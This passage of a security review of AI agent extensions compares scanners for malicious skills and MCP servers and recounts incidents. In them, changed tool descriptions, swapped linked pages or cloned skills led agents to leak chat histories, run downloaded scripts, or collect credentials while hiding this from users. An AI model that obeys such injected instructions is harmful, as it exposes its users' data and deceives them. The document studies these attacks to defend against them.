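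Much of this disagreement arises because VirusTotal looks for malware, while SkillSpector looks mostly for broad or poorly disclosed powers. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Of the 25,504 that ClawScan judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. One skill openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files through an existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100 and ClawScan judged it clean, and Koc and colleagues consider both results correct.

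The study cannot show which scanner is right, because its labels are verdicts from ClawScan, which received the scanners' results as input. SkillSpector and ClawScan both use language models, so they may agree because they share weaknesses. For 24.3% of the malicious verdicts, no scanner had flagged the skill, and ClawScan relied on other information, such as the skill's origin. Koc and colleagues call the labels a "silver standard" and suggest that people review the disputed cases.

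### Comparing scanners with human reviewers

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had people review a sample of skills from ClawHub. They started with 61,990 skills that had results from all three of a model-based scanner, a static scanner and VirusTotal. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these. To make sure the reviewers saw the same files the scanners had checked, they kept only the skills whose current version exactly matched an archive from March 2026. That left 276, from which they sampled 180. Two reviewers with software security experience labelled each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They decided that 69 of the 180 should be flagged.

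The table gives the scanners' rates, weighted to represent all 276 skills, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model-based** | 61.1% (52.9–70.2) | 81.3% (76.1–86.7) | 67.4% (56.1–78.2) |
| **Static rules** | 21.7% (16.5–27.3) | 95.4% (92.0–98.6) | 74.8% (57.3–91.9) |
| **VirusTotal** | 25.1% (19.4–31.1) | 84.5% (81.0–87.7) | 50.7% (38.9–62.6) |

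The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look into, for example about privacy or money. A flag did not mean that the skill was malicious, so VirusTotal's 25% does not measure how well it detects malware. The rates also imply that about 39% of the 276 skills met this broad standard, so the precision figures would not apply to a rarer problem. The sample includes only skills that had not changed since March, so the rates may not apply to the rest of the registry.

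Koc and colleagues argue that registries should layer several scanners because each covers a different kind of risk. This audit only modestly supports that idea. Reviewers would have flagged 24.2% of the skills that all three scanners passed. Together with the other published rates, this implies that flagging every skill that at least one scanner flagged would have had a sensitivity of about 65% and a specificity of about 69%. Sensitivity would have been four percentage points higher than with the model-based scanner alone, but specificity would have been twelve points lower. Layering may work better for malware, which this audit did not measure separately.

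### Tests on skills known to be malicious

Researchers need many known malicious skills to measure how well scanners detect them. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 such skills. Of these, 703 came from public sources, 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners, and a language model generated the other 3,214 by adding known kinds of attack to harmless skills.

The researchers ran each generated skill with a real coding agent in an isolated environment. A skill entered the benchmark if monitoring recorded an expected sign of the attack, such as a connection to a particular server, or if a different language model judged with at least 70% confidence that the run showed evidence of the attack. For attacks written in prose, this includes cases where the agent recognised the malicious instructions and refused to follow them. The label therefore means that a skill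 contains an attack, though the attack may not work. Two researchers checked 300 of the generated skills by hand and agreed with every label.

Guo and colleagues used 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub as harmless examples. They tested nine scanners in 12 configurations, six of which appear below. The specificities are calculated from the number of harmless skills that each configuration flagged.

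| Scanner | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentry, full mode** | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 76.6% |
| **Cisco, model mode** | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 63.4% |
| **AI-Infra-Guard** | Language model | 86.6% | 84.5% |
| **Cisco, static mode** | Rules | 35.6% | 90.4% |
| **Snyk Agent Scan** | Rules | 28.7% | 98.0% |
| **VirusTotal** | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 99.9% |

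Adding a language model greatly raised sensitivity but also produced many more false alarms. Guo and colleagues explain that harmless skills also install helpers, run commands and ask for access tokens, so a scanner has to judge whether the task justifies the action. Most scanners did worse on attacks written in prose than on attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught 99.2% of the code attacks and 74.8% of the prose ones. VirusTotal's specificity is probably inflated, because all 4,000 harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

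Older security tools were a poor substitute. Guo and colleagues tested 11 that were built to find malicious software packages or manipulative prompts. The tools that caught nearly all the malicious skills also flagged most of the harmless skills, and the more precise tools missed most of the attacks.

The mix of attacks in a test can change how scanners rank. On the 703 skills from public sources alone, VirusTotal's sensitivity was 87.9% rather than 21.6%. Most of those skills tried to get the user or agent to install malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. It would work well for a registry facing the same campaign again, but the 87.9% is a poor guide to how it would handle a different attacker.

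The developers of the two October 2026 scanners report better results for their own tools. The scanner from Gandhi and colleagues, using a language model for part of the work, reached 91.0% sensitivity and 98.8% specificity on a balanced sample of 1,000 MalSkillBench skills. On SkillTrustBench, a separate set of 5,520 skills, it reached 95.1% sensitivity and 92.9% specificity. These are the best combinations of the two rates in the larger tests covered here, but nobody outside the team has replicated the results yet.

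*From Instructions to Exploits* tested SCS on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills that its authors had checked by hand. Averaged over five models, sensitivity was 95.2%, and the reported accuracy implies a specificity of about 76%. The authors then ran SCS on 66,157 ClawHub skills. It flagged 2,473, and they confirmed 627 as malicious after running the flagged skills and reviewing the evidence by hand. Even if all the other flagged skills were harmless, SCS would have wrongly flagged less than 3% of the harmless skills in the registry, compared with about 24% in the benchmark. This is probably because the benchmark's harmless skills, many of them popular, do more risky-looking things than the average skill. Such benchmarks may therefore overstate the false-alarm rate for a whole registry. Sensitivity in the registry is unknown, because the authors did not review the 63,684 skills that SCS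 passed.

### What a first filter hides

Running or closely reading every skill takes a lot of work, so many projects start with a quick static filter and examine only what it flags. The sensitivity of the whole process is then the filter's sensitivity multiplied by the later steps' sensitivity. If the filter catches 60% of malicious skills and the later steps catch 95% of those, the process catches 57%, and improving the later steps cannot raise that above 60%.

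Gandhi and colleagues found this effect in two other scanners, SkillSieve and AgentSkillsScanner, which they tested on 556 cases from SkillTrustBench. When these scanners missed a bad skill, more than 97% of the time a static filter had dropped it before a language model could read it. SkillSieve had a false-alarm rate of 0.6% but found only 55.4% of the bad skills.

Liu and colleagues narrowed 98,380 skills to 157 malicious ones in three stages. They first searched for 14 patterns, using a language model to help interpret prose, and 4,287 skills matched. They then ran each match in a sandbox for up to 60 seconds, with fake credentials as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Finally, two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. The evidence for those 157 labels is strong because it includes observed behaviour as well as reading. The other 94,093 skills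 were never tested in the sandbox as candidates, so we cannot tell from this study how many malicious skills the pattern search missed.

The filter also affects the study's reported precision of 99.6%. Liu and colleagues measured it on 150 of the 157 malicious skills and 150 harmless skills from those that matched no pattern. This sample leaves out the two hardest groups to classify, harmless skills that look suspicious and malicious skills that match no pattern. Even among the unmatched skills, the reviewers disagreed about 12 drawn as harmless examples and had to replace them.

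The number of malicious skills in the collection is uncertain. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed as malicious, and classed 93.2% of those 413 as malware that had not activated during the test. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, nearly 25 times the confirmed number. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that most of the skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious on review were harmless tools, such as credential managers. The estimate of 3,850 is best read as an extrapolation from their judgement of code that nobody saw do harm.

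### A hypothetical registry

Suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills, 20 of them malicious, and its scanner has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. These numbers are invented, but both rates are within the range of the tests above.

| | Scanner flags | Scanner passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| **Total** | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

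The scanner finds 18 of the 20 malicious skills, but only 18 of its 517 flags are correct, a precision of 3.5%. If the registry blocked every flagged skill, it would block about 28 harmless skills for each malicious one. The scanner would need a specificity of about 99.8% for half of its flags to be correct at the same sensitivity.

The scan is still useful for deciding which skills people should review. At ten minutes a skill, reviewing all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours, while reviewing the 517 it flagged would take about 86. Users who install a skill that passed the scan also face a lower risk, about 1 in 4,700 instead of 1 in 500.

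A second automatic check on the flagged skills can remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first scanner and its mistakes were independent, about 16 malicious and 25 harmless skills would remain flagged. Precision would rise to 39%, but the two checks together would catch 81% of the malicious skills instead of 90%. In practice, two scanners often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Gandhi and colleagues nevertheless found that a verifying model cut their scanner's false-alarm rate on single skills from 33.5% to 4.6%, with sensitivity still at 96.0%.

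Real scanners have had precision as low as in this example. Liu and colleagues calculated that even if Cisco's pattern-based scanner had found every confirmed malicious skill in their collection, its precision would have been at most 1.1%.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most serious warnings from Snyk's scanner produced no false alarms on 100 popular skills. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, or 300 false alarms in the hypothetical registry. The same warnings caught 90–100% of 76 confirmed malicious skills. But the team had found those skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so the test could not include malicious skills that the scanner had missed entirely.

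### What scanning does well

Scanning takes little enough time and computation to apply to every skill. The fixed checks in the scanner from Gandhi and colleagues took a median of 0.04 seconds per skill, and the language model's review took 5.3 seconds. Including the verifying model, the scanner used about 6,000 input tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per skill. A registry can scan each skill once, before anyone installs it, and all users benefit.

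Scanning for known patterns works especially well against attackers who reuse material, as many do. One publisher was behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and all 85 shared 26 identical lines. A simple rule that looks for those lines would catch all 85 and almost nothing else. Such reuse also helps explain why VirusTotal did so well on the malware-delivery skills in MalSkillBench.

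Scanners also find careless mistakes by honest authors. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills and found passwords or access keys written directly into 34 ClawHub skills, some by accident and some as part of an attack. About 7% of the ClawHub skills handled credentials unsafely, for example by telling the agent to print them. Three outside analysts confirmed 53 of the 59 weaknesses reported in the GitHub collection that Gandhi and colleagues scanned. None of the affected skills was malicious, and the analysts rated 41 of the 53 as low severity.

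A correct flag for weaknesses like these need not lead to a ban. NVIDIA advises authors to upgrade or pin a vulnerable dependency, declare a missing permission or remove the behaviour that needs it, and correct a description that does not match the code.

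## Incidents in which an extension changed after approval

Scanner tests use fixed copies of extensions, so they don't show what happens when an approved extension later changes. Since 2025, security researchers have reported several cases in which a user, a maintainer or a scanner approved something that looked harmless and the agent later received something else. In three cases the researchers made the change themselves as a demonstration, and the others were real attacks. Nearly all the first-hand reports come from companies that sell security products. Outsiders can often check the technical findings, but the companies' damage estimates need more caution.

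### Demonstration: a tool description that changed

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, described how a malicious MCP server could change a tool's description after the user had approved the tool. The company's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) gave a working example six days later. Invariant Labs was promoting its own security platform for agents at the time.

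Researchers connected an agent to a trusted MCP server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to a second MCP server that they controlled. The only tool the user had to review on the second server returned a fact of the day. The next time this server started, it changed the tool's description to include instructions for misusing the WhatsApp tools. The agent then sent the user's chat history to a number the researchers had chosen. The agent didn't need to call the fact-of-the-day tool, because the tool's description was already in the model's context.

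The test harmed no real users. Invariant Labs ran both the attack and the target, so the test doesn't show how long an attacker would have gone unnoticed. Some clients showed users the description at first but did not tell them when it changed.

A client could have caught the change by comparing the new description with the approved one. Invariant Labs had recommended this kind of pinning in its first warning, and *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) also called on clients to alert users when descriptions change. Four days after the demonstration, *Introducing MCP-Scan* (Invariant Labs, 2025) announced a scanner for rug pulls and similar attacks, so Invariant Labs had an interest in publicising the problem.

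Other controls would have done less. Isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped, since the server only had to send text. The agent asked the user to confirm the outgoing WhatsApp message, but the dialog did not make the theft easy to notice. Pinning would not have stopped a second experiment, in which Invariant Labs made the agent leak the user's contacts using only an incoming WhatsApp message, with no malicious server installed.

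### Demonstration: an approved name with a new command

Cursor had a related flaw in how it handled the file that lists a project's MCP servers. Each entry has a name and the command that starts the server. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry when it first appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor then tied the approval to the name alone. Anyone who could edit the file could replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking again. The three researchers work at Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products.

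An attacker would have needed write access to the project's shared repository or to the user's machine. In the researchers' test, the replacement command gave them control of the machine every time the user opened the project. Cursor confirmed the problem in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). The flaw has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix 13 days later. According to Tenable, another security company, attackers had not exploited the flaw before its disclosure, so there is no documented harm.

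Cursor's fix adds a comparison of the whole entry with the one the user approved, so even an added space now brings back the approval prompt. The comparison covers the command but not the program it starts, which can change while the entry stays the same.

### Demonstration: a clean skill with a rewritten link

In June 2026, the security firm AIR reported a test on real users. The test used a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), the maintainers of a skill collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars accepted the skill after a few days, and every scanner that AIR tried classified it as safe. These included scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh, a skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel.

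The skill's files contained no malicious code. They told the agent to follow setup instructions on an outside web page, at an address that used Stitch's name but belonged to AIR. At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR left its files unchanged but replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's e-mail address and did nothing else.

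AIR disclosed its own test on 22 June, so the test doesn't show how long a real attacker would have stayed hidden. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the proposal and its review on GitHub and found the skill's main file still online three months later, which supports AIR's account of how the skill got in. AIR also says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. As The Hacker News points out, nobody has independently confirmed that number, and AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time.

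Pinning the skill's files would not have stopped this attack. A scanner that followed the link before the swap would have read Google's documentation, though it could have detected that the address was not Google's. It could also have flagged the editable page as a risk, but such flags would be very common, since SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that take instructions from unverified outside sources. After the swap, a repeat scan that included the linked page could have found the new instructions. A runtime monitor could have stopped the agent from running a newly downloaded script without permission.

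### Attack: a package update that copied e-mail

The postmark-mcp package was an MCP server that let agents send e-mail through Postmark, an e-mail delivery service. Its publisher copied the code of Postmark's own server and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark told The Hacker News (2025) that it was not involved with the package.

Anyone who reviewed versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 would have found a working e-mail tool. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an address belonging to the publisher. Koi, which sells a product for screening packages and extensions, found the line after its automated system flagged the new version. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

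Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's first release to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to two days later. Koi nevertheless presents the case as a betrayal of long-standing trust and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Fifteen harmless versions in two days are little reason to trust a publisher, though they may look like a track record on a package page. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the change went unreported for about eight days.

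The amount of stolen e-mail is unknown. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. It called this a guess and named no victims. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports about 1,640 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. A download doesn't mean that anyone used the package to send mail. Removing the package from npm did not delete copies already on users' machines.

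A scan of each update could have caught the change, as Koi's system did, and users who had pinned an earlier version would have kept the harmless code. Pinning the tool definitions would not have raised an alarm, because the new line did not change them. Cursor's repaired prompt would not have appeared either if a project's entry named the package without a version number.

A runtime monitor that checked the agent's tool call would have found nothing wrong, because the call listed only the recipients the user wanted and the server added the extra one afterwards. To detect the change, a monitor would have had to check the message that the server passed to Postmark. That message included the extra recipient, which is why Koi advises possible victims to search their e-mail logs for the publisher's address.

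### Attack: cloned skills that turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a larger attack that ran during July 2026. Zenity sells security software for AI agents. On 2 July the attacker copied the whole public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The repository included useful skills, and skills.sh was listing the copies by 5 July. A reviewer that day would have found nothing wrong with them, because they were identical to the originals.

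Malicious code entered other parts of the repository on 6 July. The attacker changed the skills on 11 July by adding the same malicious installation guide in seven places. The guide contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program checked 127 locations where developers commonly keep them.

Zenity Labs found the skills late on 1 August, when it ran a large batch of skills in a test environment and saw the program collecting credentials. The malicious guide had been public for 21 days. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still have to delete installed copies by hand.

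By then the counters on skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. Zenity Labs stresses that these are not separate users and that it doesn't know how many people lost data. Individual skills had up to about 300,000 recorded installs each, and anyone who installed the whole family would have been counted once for each skill. The number of victims could be far lower, partly because the program ran only if the agent followed the guide or used the altered Paperclip code.

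Installing only a reviewed version would have protected a user whose reviewer had checked the skills before 11 July, but someone who first installed and pinned them on 20 July would have pinned the malicious version. Most users probably installed the skills after 11 July, since the skills.sh trending list that day showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills, a small part of the eventual total.

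A repeat scan had a good chance of catching this change because the new guide contained the download command in plain text, which pattern rules could have matched. But the scanner would have had to read every file in the folder, since the main skill files still described legitimate tasks.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Outside analysts identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Malicious code can evidently be found quickly when people are watching new releases, but recorded downloads of both packages continued until 26 July.

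### A contrast: skills that were malicious from the first upload

The attackers behind ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub in early 2026, published malicious skills without waiting for approval or a good reputation. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 published between 27 and 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The attackers disguised them mainly as cryptocurrency trading tools and used the skills' instructions to persuade users to run commands that installed malware. The malware stole passwords, wallet keys and other credentials.

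Several groups noticed the campaign within days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) came out on 4 February, eight days after the first uploads. Koi (2026) first found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, about 12%. By 16 February, its count had risen to 824 of more than 10,700 skills, so public warnings had not stopped the uploads.

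An install-time scan could have caught these skills, because their files contained the harmful instructions from the beginning, and VirusTotal caught nearly all the real malware-delivery skills in MalSkillBench. The early Paperclip copies, however, would have passed even a perfect scan.

### No confirmed victims from a changed tool definition

By December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a malicious change to tool definitions on a live MCP server with known victims. On its reference page, the security vendor PolicyLayer uses the WhatsApp demonstration as its real-world example of such an attack, but labels it research rather than the compromise of a real user. The postmark-mcp update changed the server's code, not its tool definitions.

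The closest example of an extension changing after approval is a live server called productivity-suite. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reported it for Pillar Security, which sells AI security products. The server's two tools formatted and summarised text. After some ordinary use, it began returning different instructions, telling the agent to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. Fogel observed the switch by sending the server harmless text and found the matching code in its public repository.

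On 10 August 2026, a single GitHub account submitted 23 proposals connected with this server to unrelated software projects. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration. When Fogel checked, maintainers had closed 19, left four open and merged none. Fogel published the findings on 12 August and named no victims. A client that compared current definitions with the approved ones would have caught the switch. A scan of the published code might also have caught it, but a short sandbox test could have missed it.

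The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such attack has succeeded. An operator can restore the old definitions at any time, and the official registry keeps no versions of them, as *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) points out. Unless the client saved the definitions it received, a victim would have little evidence of the attack.

### What the cases can show

| Case | Kind | What changed | Time unnoticed | Documented harm | A check that could have caught it |
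|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WhatsApp test, April 2025** | Demonstration | Tool description | Not measured | None | Comparison with the approved description |
| **Cursor flaw, July 2025** | Demonstration | Command behind an approved name | Not measured | None | Comparison of the whole entry |
| **AIR's skill, June 2026** | Demonstration on real users | Linked web page | Not measured | AIR collected e-mail addresses, from 26,000 agents by its own count | Repeat scan of the linked page, or a block on downloaded scripts |
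| **postmark-mcp, September 2025** | Attack | Package code | About 8 days | Hidden copies of e-mail, amount unknown | Scan of each update |
| **Paperclip copies, July 2026** | Attack | Skill files | 21 days | Theft of credentials, number of victims unknown | Repeat scan or sandbox test |
| **productivity-suite, August 2026** | Attack | Tool definitions | Unknown | No known victims | Comparison with the approved definitions |
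| **ClawHavoc, January 2026** | Attack | Nothing, malicious from the start | About a week | Theft of passwords and wallet keys, number of victims unknown | Install-time scan |

Case reports are good evidence that a failure can happen and how. The incidents here involve changes to tool definitions, configuration, package code, skill files and linked pages, so a client that pins only one of these would miss changes to the others. Pinning also fails if the client doesn't verify what it receives. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind that AIR disclosed in four major coding agents in September 2026.

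The reports cannot show how often approved extensions turn malicious, because none of them includes a count of how many extensions in a known approved set later changed. Researchers created three of the cases, and the attacks are only those that somebody found. The delays of 8 and 21 days have the same bias, since attacks that are still hidden have no end date and are not in the table.

Security companies have more reason to publicise a dramatic attack than an ordinary mistake. *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of 21,643 MCP servers, attributes the serious weaknesses it found mainly to unsafe default settings rather than sophisticated attacks.

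## How often extensions change and how a change can be detected

Several studies in 2026 tracked whole registries and large collections of skills to measure how often extensions change. In the official MCP registry, about one server record in eight changed within a month, and a small group of servers accounted for most of the changes. None of the studies measured how many changes were malicious, but most were probably routine. A client or registry can easily detect changes to text it keeps a copy of, but changes to code that runs elsewhere are much harder to detect.

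### The official MCP registry over 89 days

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reconstructs the history of the official MCP registry from 120 copies saved between 30 April and 28 July 2026. During that period, the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers, and 19,099 different servers appeared in it. Bharti detected changes between consecutive copies by comparing hashes of each server's whole record and of its description, which is at most 100 characters long.

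Within 30 days, some part of the record changed for 11.9% of the servers present at the start, and the description changed for 3.3%. The share with any change was fairly stable, ranging from 11.4% to 12.3% across three separate 30-day periods. Over 89 days, the shares rose to 19.1% and 6.9%, but these figures come from much less data.

Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti could observe often enough, 75.2% never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all 15,805 changes. New servers changed more often than old ones. In a group that Bharti followed for ten weeks from arrival, the rate fell from about 20 changes a day per 1,000 servers in the first week to about 7 in the tenth.

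These figures describe only the registry's records, so the operator of the weather server could rewrite get_weather completely and still be among the 75.2%.

### Why the daily rate gives the wrong answer

On a typical day, 1.465% of the servers in the registry changed. It is tempting to work out a monthly figure from this rate. If every server had the same chance of changing each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

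1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 0.358, or 35.8%.

The measured share was 11.9%, a third of that. Over 89 days the same formula gives 73.1%, against a measured 19.1%.

The formula fails because it treats all servers as equally likely to change, but the same servers change repeatedly. In a registry of 100 servers where one changes every day and the other 99 never do, the daily rate is 1%. The formula therefore predicts that 26% of servers will have changed after 30 days, when only 1% will have.

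The difference matters to anyone relying on an old review. The formula suggests that half of all reviewed records will be out of date after about 47 days, but in Bharti's data four in five were unchanged after 89 days.

The 3.3% figure can also lead to an underestimate. In the first version of the paper, Bharti used it to estimate that a registry would have to recheck about 20 changed descriptions a day, but a direct count for the last 30 days gave 38.7 a day. The 3.3% figure includes each changed server only once, however often it changed, and excludes servers that arrived during the month.

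### The census of August 2026

*Same Name, Different Server* used the registry's version history, which went back to September 2025. Of the 21,643 servers in the registry, 8,900 had more than one published version. Of those, 4,547 (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or remote addresses between versions. The 4,547 include 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) that had kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host.

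The protocol does not notify clients of such a move if they already have the server installed. The paper considers most of the moves routine migrations but notes that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

The census's 51.1% and Bharti's 11.9% have different denominators and cover different periods, so they do not contradict each other. The census figure leaves out the 12,743 servers with a single version, which had no later version to compare. The 4,547 changed servers are 21% of the whole registry.

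| Measurement | Servers counted | Period | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel, any part of the record** | All present at the start | 30 days | 11.9% |
| **Panel, description** | All present at the start | 30 days | 3.3% |
| **Panel, any part of the record** | All present at the start | 89 days | 19.1% |
| **Census, description, packages or address** | 8,900 with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
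| **Census, description, packages or address** | All 21,643 | Up to 11 months | 21.0% |
| **Census, moved to another host** | 8,900 with several versions | Up to 11 months | 4.2% |
| **Census, moved to another host** | All 21,643 | Up to 11 months | 1.7% |

The 19.1% and 21.0% figures are close partly by coincidence. The panel counts any difference in the record as a change, while the census does not count a new version number if the description, packages and addresses stay the same.

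Both studies found that many changes come early. In the census, at least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published, probably because their publishers were correcting new entries. A scan made at publication is therefore especially likely to go out of date. A registry could fix much of this by scanning new entries again a week or two later.

The address listed for a remote extension rarely changes from one month to the next. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) compared registry entries in October and November 2026. Of 991 entries, 984 listed the same address, six listed a different one and one listed none.

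### Whether changing servers are riskier

The census also ran a pattern-based scanner on the code of 14,353 servers. Servers that had rewritten a description or moved to another host without changing any identifier had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. One person checked 42 findings from each of seven classes by hand to judge how far to trust them.

| Weakness reported by the scanner | Correct findings out of 42 | Precision |
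|---|---|---|
| **Dependency without a fixed version** | 39 | 93% |
| **Passing a caller's login token on to another service** | 33 | 79% |
| **Accepting network connections without a login** | 30 | 71% |
| **Fetching any web address a caller supplies** | 30 | 71% |
| **Careless handling of passwords and keys** | 16 | 38% |
| **Broader access than the task needs** | 10 | 24% |
| **Input that could run as a command** | 7 | 17% |

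The scanner did well when a short piece of text, such as a version range in a list of dependencies, was enough to show whether a weakness existed, but badly when that depended on what the program later did with a value. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Most of the servers in that 7.6% accepted connections without a login.

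The link between change and weakness is a correlation based on the uncorrected findings. The paper's explanation is that carelessly run projects tend to have both unstable records and weak code. A change is therefore a reason to look at a server again, but poor evidence of an attack. The scanner found no tool definitions with hidden instructions to the model in any of the 14,353 servers. It could have missed disguised ones, but openly malicious definitions must have been very rare at the time of the census.

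### Changes in tool definitions

The official registry's records contain no tool definitions, so researchers have to run the servers to see how the definitions change. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers from the npm package registry. By the latest version, publishers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and removed another 22.1%. These servers averaged 18 versions each, so they were much more active than a typical server in the official registry.

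The most common changes were reworded descriptions and new tools. A client that warns about every rewording would flag the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration, which also reworded a description, but most of its warnings would be about ordinary maintenance.

Changes made without malicious intent can also make an agent perform worse. The same researchers had 12 models do tasks with the original servers and with versions that a language model had updated in realistic ways. With the updated versions, task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Checking for changes can therefore be useful even to people who are not worried about attacks.

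### How skills change on GitHub

Skills change often too. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 40% of 7,959 sampled SKILL.md files had been revised. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted a file as unrevised if they could not copy its repository in time.

In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills and 750,898 changes to them. They included only skills with more than three recorded commits (saved changes), so their data cannot show how many skills never change. Of the skills they studied, 58.5% had fewer than five changes after their creation and 4% had more than 20. As in the MCP registry, a small minority accounted for much of the change.

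Changes to skills come in bursts. Huang and colleagues found that 83.1% of changes came within a week of the previous one. But Wang and colleagues found that 66% of revisions came more than a week after the first version, so a review during the first week would have missed them.

The number of versions is a poor measure of how much a skill has changed. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found 969 software-engineering skills on ClawHub with a single version and 12 with more than 20, but some of the long histories consisted of repeated releases with no real changes.

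Most revisions appear to be ordinary upkeep. Huang and colleagues used a language model to label the reason for each change in 5,628 frequently revised skills. About half of the changes improved something that already worked, for example by adding missing steps or making the skill easier for an agent to find. The model's labels matched human labels 84% of the time.

Ordinary maintenance can still change what an agent does. In 55% of the revised skills that Wang and colleagues compared, the author had added or deleted a rule or a step in a procedure. The researchers' software found new shell commands in 12% of the skills and new file paths in 18%, although it missed many of these. The researchers also gave four agents the old and new versions of a skill for tasks where an added rule applied. With the new version, agents took the required action 16 to 36 percentage points more often. The effect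 was about half as large when the agents could decide whether to read the skill. A reviewer who checks only the scripts in an update would miss changes to rules and procedures.

None of these figures measures how often a skill changes on a user's machine, because a change on GitHub reaches an installed copy only through an update.

### Pinning and renewed consent

With pinning, a client can detect any change in text or files that it can read. For the definition of get_weather, it works like this:

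1. When the user approves the tool, the client puts the definition into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order, and stores a hash of it.
2. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the client does the same with the new definition.
3. If the hashes match, the client carries on. If they differ, it blocks the tool until somebody has reviewed the change.

The standard form prevents false alarms. When Bharti first compared stored hashes with the registry's current descriptions, 781 descriptions appeared to have changed, but 34 of them differed only because one program had removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the other had not.

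A hash shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. A corrected spelling mistake and a new instruction to copy private files both produce a different hash. If a user has 20 MCP servers and they change as often as the registry as a whole, two or three of their records will change each month. A user who is asked to approve that many harmless changes may start approving them without reading. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also warns of gradual change, in which no single step looks alarming. A client can make gradual change easier to spot by showing how the new version differs from the last fully reviewed version, as well as from the previous one.

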